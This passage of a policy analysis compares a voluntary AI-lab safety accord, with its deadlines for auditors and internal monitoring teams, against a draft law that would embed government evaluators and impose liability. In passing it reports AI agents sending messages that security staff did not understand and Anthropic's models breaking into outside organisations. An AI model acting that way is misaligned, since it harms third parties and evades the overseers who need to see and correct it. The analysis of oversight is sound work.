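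The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
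| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is complying |

These dates make the accord easier to enforce through public pressure. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have visibly broken its promise. But companies can easily keep their promises without changing much. They have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, though Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. They also only have to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

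The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards the auditors could apply. Each company will also write its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company with weak standards had met all of them and that another with demanding standards had failed some. Publishing the standards with the audit results would at least let readers see the difference.

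### Voluntary audits or government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act, a draft law in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. As of 4 December it was only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

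The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies should have auditors about three months after signing it, while most of the draft law's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the law in early 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a company will probably have automated the work of its best researchers by then. A voluntary scheme is also easier to change if it works badly, and companies may speak more openly to an auditor they have chosen than to an official who can punish them. OpenAI adds that the government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models. This concern is fair, but a government can hire experts, and it will have more reason to hire them once they have the right to enter the companies.

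Government evaluators would have two advantages over the accord's auditors. A company could not dismiss them for asking about an awkward subject, whereas it could dismiss an auditor or withdraw the access it has pledged to embedded evaluators. They would also be inside the company before an incident, so they would not need to know which model to ask about. An official working alongside OpenAI's research teams in late May might have heard about the agents' messages, and would have had a much better chance of doing so than someone reading a quarterly summary. Even then, the official could have missed them, since the company's own security leaders did not understand them.

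The liability rule deals with a different problem, which is that much of the harm from a badly contained test falls on other people. Suppose that better isolation costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $20 million accident from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is

(0.10 − 0.02) × $20 million = $1.6 million

so the isolation is worth buying. But if the company would bear only a quarter of the damage, it expects to save just $400,000, and has a financial reason not to bother. Making it pay for all the damage removes that reason.

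Liability could also discourage companies from looking for accidents. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know until Anthropic searched its records and told them. A company that expected to pay damages for any accident it found might decide not to search. The law could reduce this problem by lowering the damages for incidents that a company finds and reports itself, or by letting the government's evaluators search the records.

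Governments can also misuse power over AI companies. Officials who can block models might favour a friendly company or punish a critical one, and if evaluators reported only to those officials, the public would have to rely on trust as much as before. The secret testing framework is a poor precedent. A law that places evaluators inside companies should therefore require the evaluators to publish what they can, and should let courts review any decision to block a model.

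The two approaches are compatible, and the accord could be useful while Congress debates. If the auditors hired in December publish what they asked to see and what each company refused to show them, legislators will know much better which powers a government evaluator needs.
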